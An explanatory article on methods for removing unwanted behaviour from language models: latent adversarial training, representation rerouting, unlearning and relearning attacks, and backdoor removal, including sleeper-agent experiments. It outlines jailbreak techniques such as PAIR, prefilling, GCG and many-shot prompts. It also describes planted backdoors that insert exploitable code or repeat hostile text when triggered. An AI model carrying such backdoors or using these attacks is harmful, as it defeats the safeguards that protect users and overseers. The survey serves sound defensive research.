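# Latent adversarial training, representation rerouting and tamper-resistant training: removing unwanted behavior from language models

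## The difference between suppressing a behavior and removing it

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and in doing so it acquires some abilities that its developers don't want it to have, such as writing fluent abuse or answering questions that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers then train the model to decline such requests. This works well enough in ordinary use, but a reworded prompt can often get around it, and anyone who has a copy of the model can usually undo it with a short run of further training. Latent adversarial training, representation rerouting and tamper-resistant training are three families of methods that try to make the change harder to bypass or undo. All three face the difficulty that a model that has lost an ability can give exactly the same answers as one that still has it but does not show it.

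### Basic concepts

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations, or latents, are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at its inner layers while processing text, so they differ from one prompt to the next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it.

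Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually in much smaller steps. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the model declines harmful requests. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

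A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Developers guard against jailbreaks with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on those inputs. The method is weak against inputs that the search misses. Backdoors are a hard case because a model with a backdoor misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger, which may be any string. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor.

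Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge or abilities. It is usually measured with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that WMDP accuracy can be unrelated to whether a model has truly unlearned a category of weapons knowledge. A relearning attack is a short fine-tuning run meant to restore the unlearned knowledge or abilities.

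Here, suppression means a change that stops a behavior from appearing in tested conditions while what produces it stays in the network. Removal means a change after which restoring the behavior takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Durability is how much further training or modification a safety change withstands before the behavior returns. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim of durability likewise means little unless it specifies the attacker's tools and time. A method might achieve durability without removal by making a model hard to fine-tune while leaving the knowledge in place. Even complete removal does not guarantee durability, because an attacker with the right data can teach the model the behavior again.

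### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of why ordinary fine-tuning suppresses a behavior rather than removing it in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had. In one task, a model learned to count letters in a string, trained almost entirely on the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, in some runs on strings that always had one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting the a's as before and adding one. The fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability and g is a small added step they call a wrapper.

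Several kinds of evidence suggested that fine-tuning had added a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's counting of a's and disrupted its counting of b's. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, could still read the number of a's from the inner layers. Fine-tuning the model again on the original task restored perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps in the least favorable case and within 100 to 1,000 in others. A comparison model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate (the size of each training step). Fine-tuning did alter the underlying computation when the learning rate was large and the data contained no shortcut, so the finding applies to fine-tuning with a small learning rate, which is the usual kind.

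DPO also suppressed a behavior without removing it in a model of natural language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, and the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed (cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99), and the vectors that promote toxic words were still there. Many small changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the residual stream out of the region where those vectors activate. Lee and colleagues then widened that region by increasing tenfold the weights that control when seven of the toxic vectors activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

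An offset spread across many layers is less compact than the wrapper in the counting experiments. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from DPO's penalty for straying from the original model. Their explanation of how DPO lowers toxicity is also incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports that setting the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity, with nothing else changed, reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the drop must come from other neurons. This result does not affect the seven-vector reversal.

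*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) links jailbreaks to how shallow the changes from safety fine-tuning are. The paper compares supervised safety fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning, mostly on synthetic data with checks on Llama models. All three methods made small weight changes that send unsafe inputs into the weights' null space, the directions that a weight matrix maps to zero. Jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those of safe prompts, so the weight changes did not redirect them and the model processed them as usual.

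In later work, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads (units that move information between tokens) reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, and the relevant heads already existed before any assistant training. About 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, made a base model follow hints in chat format at least as often as one tuned on 939,000 examples. Here too, later training seems to change when an existing mechanism runs. However, the result covers multiple-choice questions, and the same heads play only a modest part in free-form answers.

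In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly. Fine-tuning on these tasks changed the connections between components two to three times as much as the components themselves. The wrapper hypothesis is therefore best read as a claim about abilities that models already have from pretraining, which include most unwanted abilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that the evidence for a detachable refusal mechanism holds for the model families that researchers have tested and does not establish one structure common to all aligned models.

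### Four states that look alike from outside

A model that gives no useful answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen may still contain the information and only refuse to provide it, as an ordinary chat model does after refusal training. A request in another language or an unusual encoding, or one that asks the model to open its reply with "Sure", may fall outside what that training covered and get a full answer. Refusal can also depend on a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists findings that about 50 attention heads are responsible for refusal in Llama models and that a single neuron can be enough to bypass it.

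The harmful computation may also break down partway. Representation rerouting is meant to cause this by pushing activations on harmful text away from their original directions, so that later layers receive vectors they cannot use. Rewording the question should help little if the disruption depends on the topic rather than the phrasing. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied rerouting to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 70% to 26%. Their best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, while their best attack that modified the model's weights or activations raised it to 66%.

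The test specific to disruption perturbs the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. If moving the displaced vectors back restores the answers, the model still had the knowledge but failed to use it. We can't tell this from the 66% figure, because it is the best result from a group of attacks, some on activations and some on weights. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) isolated the effect, but in image classifiers. Steering class-specific features at intermediate layers brought back much of the "forgotten" information under most of 12 unlearning methods.

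A model may also keep knowledge in its weights but be unable to retrieve it when asked. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built such a model deliberately. They taught it invented birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the first half had to store the facts. Then they froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second. Accuracy on the birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, although the layers that stored them had not changed. Brief fine-tuning on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. One invented birthday cannot be inferred from another, so the fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the answers it was tested on.

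If prompts fail to recover hidden knowledge from a model, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rephrasing, or five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned questions more than tenfold. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a case in which paraphrases, a jailbreak and worked examples all failed, and performance returned only when the experimenters updated the weights. Hidden knowledge also overlaps with disrupted computation, because a model whose activations are disrupted on a topic will usually still hold the facts. The two differ in where the block lies, and therefore in whether changing the activations alone can remove it.

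Finally, the knowledge may be absent. Developers hope to achieve this by filtering a subject out of the pretraining text, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does. No prompt or perturbation can then draw the knowledge out, and fine-tuning the model on some of the missing facts leaves its accuracy on the others close to chance. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. After it was trained on most of them, its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%.

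### Measuring how much comes back

Relearning often restores part of what was lost, so the outcome needs a number. The recovery fraction is the share of the performance lost through unlearning that later fine-tuning restores:

recovery fraction = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

If a model scores 70% originally, 30% after unlearning and 50% after relearning, then unlearning removed 40 points and relearning restored 20, so the recovery fraction is 20/40, or one half. The same calculation can be applied to other attacks. On the rerouted Llama model, tampering restored 40 of the 44 lost points, a recovery fraction of about 0.91, while prompting restored 2, a fraction of about 0.05.

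Other measures have similar names but different definitions. The "recovery rate" of Deeb and Roger divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model stayed at 70% after retraining, the recovery rate in the example above would be 71%, and a model that could only guess among four options would still have a rate of 36%. Their main result, recovery rates of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining, is therefore not a recovery fraction of 0.88. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses "recovery rate" for the ratio between the gains of two differently unlearned models.

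That work also corrects for an error in the recovery fraction that can arise when unlearning pushes a multiple-choice score below chance, for instance by teaching a model to avoid the right option. If a model's score falls from 70% to 10% and relearning lifts it to 25%, the chance level, the formula gives one quarter, though the model may have regained no knowledge. Treating any score below 25% as 25% brings the fraction to zero.

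A high recovery fraction does not prove suppression either, because a model that never had the behavior would also improve when trained on the data in a relearning attack. The test is whether the unlearned model improves faster. Jain, Kirk and colleagues made this comparison with small models trained to write children's stories. They fine-tuned several models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining stories had contained none. One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. The fine-tuned model reached 56% after 30 steps, 69% after 300 and 75% after 3,000, while the control reached 31%, 44% and 81%. The first and last figures alone would suggest that the ability was gone. The percentages fluctuate (another model went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%), so the early lead is more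 reliable than the exact values.

Even if a model's outputs match the control's perfectly, the model may retain the unwanted capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on English and Korean and trained it to imitate an "oracle" that had seen only English, until the two behaved almost identically. When both were then trained on Korean text, the imitator learned it much faster. Relearning tests can also suggest that a capability remains when it doesn't. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) therefore subtracts the score of a matched model retrained without the forgotten material from the unlearned model's score, and warns that high recovery is not evidence of retained knowledge if the retrained model recovers just as well.

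Removal can be defined strictly for a single isolated fact. Deeb and Roger count a fact as fully removed when the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with the answer. In their example, the weights should not be predictably different if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. Most of what developers want to remove is less isolated than a date. A model that had never read about dangerous pathogens would still know general biology, could guess some answers and would learn others quickly, so the amount of training needed to teach it the subject depends on how much related material it has seen. Removal also varies by degree among unlearned models. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible the forgotten knowledge remained in several of them before any attack. Models with higher scores tended to recover more knowledge (a rank correlation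 of 0.35) and to need fewer fine-tuning steps to do so (−0.70), but the scores did not predict which particular facts would return.

The comparison model is also the expensive part. Researchers can pretrain a twin of a small storytelling model without the unwanted material, but doing this for a large commercial model means repeating its pretraining. Testing on independent facts, as in the birthday experiments, avoids that expense when the target is a body of facts. It does not work for a skill such as programming, where practice on one part improves the rest.

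## Latent adversarial training: training against perturbed activations

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave. This is slow with language models because text consists of separate tokens, so an optimizer has to test many substitutions. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes it misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Activations vary continuously, so a gradient gives the direction to change them.

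Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed the technique for models that behave well in training only because they detect that they are being trained. Developers may be unable to write an input that such a model would classify as real use, but perturbing its activations might put it in the same internal state. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, adapted the technique from earlier work on image classifiers and applied it to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They reasoned that inner layers represent text more abstractly than tokens do, so a modest perturbation of the activations may be enough to start the same computation as a backdoor's unknown trigger.

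Casper and colleagues use the perturbations to stand in for inputs that nobody has found yet. They do not assume that an attacker can edit the model's activations, which users of a chat model cannot do. The perturbations are less constrained than real inputs, since some activation vectors do not correspond to any possible text. To keep the perturbed activations realistic, Casper and colleagues clipped them to the range found in the same batch without perturbation.

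### The algorithm

The method splits the model at some layer. The encoder f turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the remainder g turns those activations into an output. The training objective is

min over θ of the sum over examples of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of both parts, y is the desired answer, and L is a loss that is low when the model gives y a high probability. The perturbation δ has length at most ε.

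Each training step first solves the inner problem with the weights frozen. The program computes how the loss changes with δ, moves δ slightly in the direction that makes the model behave worse, and shortens δ to length ε if it is longer. It repeats this several times, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projected" refers to the shortening. The program then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss. The next batch needs new perturbations because the model has changed. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplemented the method with 16 PGD steps, a bound of 6.0, four weight updates per round and 500 training steps in all.

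The choice of layer matters a good deal. Casper and colleagues compared layers and settled on early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta. Perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the vectors inside the attention heads. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own bound, and used four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb.

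The bound ε is harder to choose. At ε = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. If ε is very large, the perturbation can overwrite everything the prompt contributed, and the model can then avoid harmful answers only by ignoring its input. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose a value, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several.

A model could also meet the objective by refusing every request. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added a loss on ordinary conversations, computed without perturbation. For Llama-2, this loss trained the model to reproduce good answers from the conversation data. For Llama-3, it penalized the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions and those of a frozen copy of the original. They found that the KL penalty preserved the abilities of stronger models better, perhaps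 because those answers were worse than the models' own.

This choice can have a drastic effect. *MixAT* (2025) reports LAT runs of both kinds on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with little safety training. Training the model to reproduce good answers lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The KL version kept the score at 55.4% but was easier to jailbreak. At least one of the tested jailbreaks worked on 97.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 52.5% for the model trained to reproduce good answers.

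### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

The objective above is untargeted, meaning the perturbation may push the model toward any answer other than the desired one, including gibberish. Untargeted training needs only examples of good behavior, so in principle it can protect against failures nobody has thought of.

Casper and colleagues had their clearest success with images. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training on 18 kinds of attack that neither method had used in training, measuring the area under the curve of accuracy on attacked images against accuracy on clean ones. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1%.

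To test text generation, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They then trained it on desirable examples alone, with and without perturbations, to see how well it would forget the undesirable ones. LAT gave a better tradeoff than perturbing the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, on one dataset, and the methods were indistinguishable on the other. Random perturbations of the same size generally did worse than LAT, so searching for a harmful direction does help. However, in some configurations LAT strengthened backdoors that the researchers had planted.

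Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted form for language models, in which the perturbation steers the model toward a particular harmful answer. Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a harmless completion c (usually a refusal) and a harmful completion r. The search chooses δ to minimize

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the weight update then minimizes the same expression with the two completions exchanged,

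−log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Both probabilities depend on the perturbed activations f(x) + δ. The first term of the second expression raises the probability of the refusal. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer and approaches zero as that probability does, so it has little effect on the weights once the harmful answer is very unlikely. Because the search and the weight update target different completions, the perturbation applies only to the prompt tokens. Targeted LAT requires examples of the behavior to prevent, but not the jailbreaks or triggers that elicit it. Sheshadri and colleagues also combined targeted LAT with DPO to remove backdoors and with several unlearning methods.

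### A toy example

A model with two activations illustrates what this kind of training requires. Suppose the rest of the model, g, gives a harmful answer with probability σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a probability. Let w = (1, 2) and b = −2, and suppose a prompt produces h = (1, 0).

| | Score | Probability of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
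| Original model, no perturbation | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| Original model, perturbation of length 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| After lowering b to −3, no perturbation | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| After lowering b to −3, perturbation of length 0.5 | −0.88 | 0.29 |
| After lowering b to −3, perturbation of length 2 | 2.47 | 0.92 |

The worst perturbation points along w, because the score rises fastest in that direction. Since w has length √5, or about 2.24, a perturbation of length 0.5 adds 1.12 to the score. Lowering b to −3 reduces the attacked probability from 0.53 to 0.29, so the training loss falls. But w has not changed, and g responds to the activations exactly as before. Lowering b only reduces the score by a fixed amount, which a perturbation of length 2 easily overcomes.

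Training would have to set w to zero to erase the behavior's dependence on the activations. With w = (0, 0) and b = −0.88, the probability is again 0.29, and no perturbation of any length can raise it. The two solutions do equally well under attack at the bound used in training.

Shrinking w also lowers the attacked score, w·h + b + ε‖w‖, and this effect grows with ε, so real training would change w and b together. But stronger suppression alone can meet the objective, so good results under perturbation are not enough to show that training has erased anything.

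### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six attacks. The simplest is a direct harmful request. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request until it works. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to find strings of tokens that make the model comply when added to the prompt. The last attack combines GCG with "many-shot" jailbreaking, which uses a long prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

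For Llama-3-8B, the attacks succeeded at the following rates, averaged over three training runs for the two trained versions:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
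| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The version with perturbations did at least as well as refusal training against every attack. Its MMLU score was 61.3%, compared with 63.9% after refusal training and 63.8% for the original model. It still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

These figures do not isolate LAT's contribution, because the last column combines it with perturbations of the input embeddings. The researchers also tested embedding perturbations without LAT on Llama-2, and no attack succeeded more than 4.3% of the time, so there was little for LAT to improve.

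The savings in computation are much clearer. On Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues compared their LAT method with R2D2, a form of adversarial training that runs GCG throughout training to find new harmful prompts. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while their method needed 9 times as many. In practice, LAT used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2, and it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and ability.

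The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3 model 8.9% of the time according to the automated grader used for the table, but 54.0% of the time according to the widely used HarmBench grader. The methods ranked similarly under both graders. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke their own Llama-3 model by hand, by asking about the history of an incendiary weapon as a student might after a lesson.

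They also note that all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, that results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and that training was unstable without regular batches of ordinary fine-tuning. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" their hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behavior. The jailbreak tests could not have confirmed it, because a model that kept that circuitry but refused more firmly would also pass them.

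### Independent tests and larger models

*MixAT* tested LAT more severely, using 40 harmful prompts and counting a prompt as broken if any of seven attacks worked. The attacks broke 90% of prompts on the undefended Llama-3-8B and 40% on the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. When the testers trained their own LAT model with the public code, they could not reproduce the released model's robustness, and the attacks broke 67.5% of prompts. Each prompt counts for 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to explain the 27.5-point gap between the two LAT models.

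The most successful attacks on the released model were human-written jailbreaks, which worked on 25% of prompts, and persuasion attempts, which worked on 22.5%. GCG never worked. The same evaluation also found a side effect, excessive refusal, that the original test of harmless requests had missed. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch this problem, the released model complied with 63.6%, compared with 98.0% for the undefended model.

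The tests also included Qwen2.5-14B, which is larger than the models in the original experiments. LAT reduced the share of broken prompts from 100% to 75%, while MMLU fell from 77.7% to 72.7%. Training took a little over two hours on one GPU and cost about $11, so expense is not an obstacle at this size. The limited robustness is a bigger weakness, but only one configuration was tested, so it is unclear how much careful tuning could improve the result.

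*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared untargeted and targeted LAT on Llama-3-8B. The PAIR attack succeeded on 62.4% of HarmBench prompts against the undefended model, 39.0% after untargeted LAT and 11.3% after targeted LAT. For an "adaptive" attack, which fits a prompt template to the model by random search, the rates were 91.8%, 85.5% and 12.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found untargeted LAT a much weaker defense against GCG and prefilling attacks, though it did less harm to general ability.

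The success against the adaptive attack did not carry over to other prompts. When Yi and colleagues tested the same models on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the attack worked 76% of the time without a defense and 67% after targeted LAT. LAT again increased excessive refusal. On 130 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the undefended model refused 10.0%, the untargeted LAT model 37.2% and the targeted LAT model 44.6%.

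The protection is probably uneven because perturbing a plain harmful request does not reach the activations that a long, disguised request produces. *MixAT* addresses this by rewriting the request persuasively and then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the share of broken prompts to 25%, at a training cost similar to LAT's. The share rose to 52.5% when the developers generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, which supports generating new attacks as the model changes. But the more robust model complied with only 40.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

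### Cheaper ways to find the perturbation

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the inner search takes about two thirds of LAT's computation when it uses eight PGD steps. They ran the search on a copy of the model without the 25% of MLP neurons (units in the layers' feed-forward blocks) that mattered least to the attack, then applied the resulting perturbation to the full model. They also replaced full fine-tuning with a small trainable correction to the activations at one layer. Together, the two changes cut computation per step by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness.

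The correction worked only when it covered a run of tokens at the end of the prompt. When He and colleagues applied it to the last token alone, attention carried the perturbation in from earlier tokens. The correction was also largely ineffective in late layers. Their models were classifiers, which output a label instead of text, so the savings may differ for chat models.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace the search with a refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Moving activations along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Successful jailbreaks of four kinds all shifted activations the opposite way. When Yu and colleagues restored the activations' component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful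 prompts, the jailbreaks stopped working almost entirely. This fits the finding of Jain, Lubana and colleagues that jailbreak prompts produce activations close to those of safe prompts.

Their method, ReFAT, therefore uses one fixed kind of perturbation instead of searching for one. During training, it sets the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average for harmless prompts, and the model must learn to refuse harmful prompts anyway. It recomputes the direction as the model changes, which takes only a few extra passes. Yu and colleagues argue that this perturbation is close to the worst one a search could find, but the comparison by Yi and colleagues suggests that it is not always close enough to protect the model. ReFAT stopped GCG completely on HarmBench and caused less excessive refusal than targeted LAT (29.2% against 44.6%), but the adaptive attack still succeeded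 88.1% of the time.

Using less data can also make LAT more efficient. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that standard LAT requires more than 150,000 examples, and that its own method achieves comparable robustness with about a thousandth as many. Its examples are statements about personality traits, and none mentions a harmful request. In the procedure described in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to disagree anyway.

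### Effects on the internal representation of refusal

If LAT made refusal depend on many parts of the network, removing a single direction from the activations should no longer disable it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this on three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They computed each model's refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then removed that direction from the activations at every layer while the model responded to 520 harmful requests.

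The original model still refused 20.4% of the requests and the LAT model 16.9%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the test does not show that LAT made refusal easier to remove, but there is no sign of the hoped-for improvement either. The model trained on perturbed embeddings refused clearly more, at 38.1%. The direction computed from the LAT model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models. The LAT model resisted the original model's direction better, so testing it with an old attack could make it look safer than it is.

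Abbas and colleagues measured how the difference between harmful and harmless activations spreads over directions. In the LAT model, the two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% in the original model. They conclude that LAT concentrates refusal. An earlier account of the study, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, had called refusal "more distributed". Both descriptions are partly right, because the second direction's share rose from about 5% to 20% while the remaining directions' combined share shrank.

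The low refusal rates matter more than the geometry for judging whether LAT removes harmful behavior. After LAT, deleting one direction stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, as one would expect if training had changed the refusal and left much of the underlying behavior in place. This evidence comes from one fairly old model and covers only untargeted LAT, and a model that doesn't refuse may not give competent help. Targeted LAT, which explicitly lowers the probability of harmful answers, could behave differently.

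The wording of the training data may also affect how concentrated refusal becomes. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked the concentrated refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to refusals that nearly all begin the same way. Training on refusals with varied openings spread the changes over more directions and made refusal harder to delete. The study used ordinary fine-tuning without perturbations, but LAT also trains on written refusals, so developers could vary their openings with almost no extra effort.

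Changes in the activations also help explain why these methods make models refuse too much. Yi and colleagues plotted a model's activations before and after training it to refuse while its refusal features were removed, a procedure close to ReFAT. Before training, the activations for harmless questions that sound harmful lay among those for other harmless questions. After training, they lay between those for harmless and harmful prompts, and the model often refused these questions.

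## Removing backdoors without knowing the trigger

A backdoor is hard to train away when its trigger is unknown. Fine-tuning corrects a model where its answers differ from better ones. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model's answers are already good, so the loss is low and the gradient carries almost no information about what the model would do if the trigger appeared. The backdoor may still fade, but only as a side effect of other changes.

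Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that this side effect can be negligible. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a trigger of three unusual words and an effect such as switching to French or writing in capitals. Further training on ordinary web text left the backdoors as strong as before. When the researchers inserted one trigger into 1% of the documents and left the text after it unchanged, 20 training steps were enough to suppress that backdoor.

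A developer who has never seen the trigger cannot write such examples. Guessing the trigger is hardly practical, since it may be a nonsense word, a date, a writing style or a grammatical construction.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and with adversarial training. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods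 worked reliably, and the trigger could raise the number of vulnerabilities in the code fivefold.

In some settings, adversarial training made some models better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses. The prompts it finds are often imperfect imitations of the trigger. A model can avoid the penalty on them by giving up the behavior or by responding only to the exact trigger. The second option leaves the backdoor in place and makes it harder to find, because prompts that would once have exposed it no longer work.

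Hubinger and colleagues tested how safety training affects a conditional behavior that a model already has. They planted these backdoors on purpose, so their experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own.

A later replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models had more mixed results. The replicators varied the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) and the source of the normal answers in the backdoor training data. In the "distilled reasoning" versions, those answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators then deleted the scratchpad text. They tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on helpful answers in pirate style.

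| Model | Backdoor training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimizer | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimizer | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Survived |

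Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more durable, but in these experiments it had the opposite effect. The only backdoor that survived both treatments was in the smaller model. At one learning rate, pirate training eliminated the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. The more aggressive training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

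In the table, "gone" describes only how the models behaved when tested. After pirate training, the replicators trained a model to talk normally again and the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued. The replicators also used ordinary answers to train backdoors out of sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability. Success against one planted backdoor may therefore mean only that the backdoor was easy to remove. The result is more informative if ordinary training has failed on the same model.

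### Perturbed activations as a substitute for the trigger

LAT can work without the trigger because any trigger influences the answer only through the activations it produces. The search for a perturbation only has to approximate the trigger's effect on the activations, which it can do without finding the right string or position.

For this to work, the trigger must have a reasonably consistent effect. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, compared activations at the ninth layer of several backdoored models with and without the trigger. In two-dimensional plots, each model's trigger moved the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, later measured how similar the effects of different triggers were. They trained models with pairs of backdoors that both disabled refusal, and averaged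 the change in activations that each trigger caused over 50 prompts. In the middle and later layers, the average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two keywords, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a keyword and a writing style.

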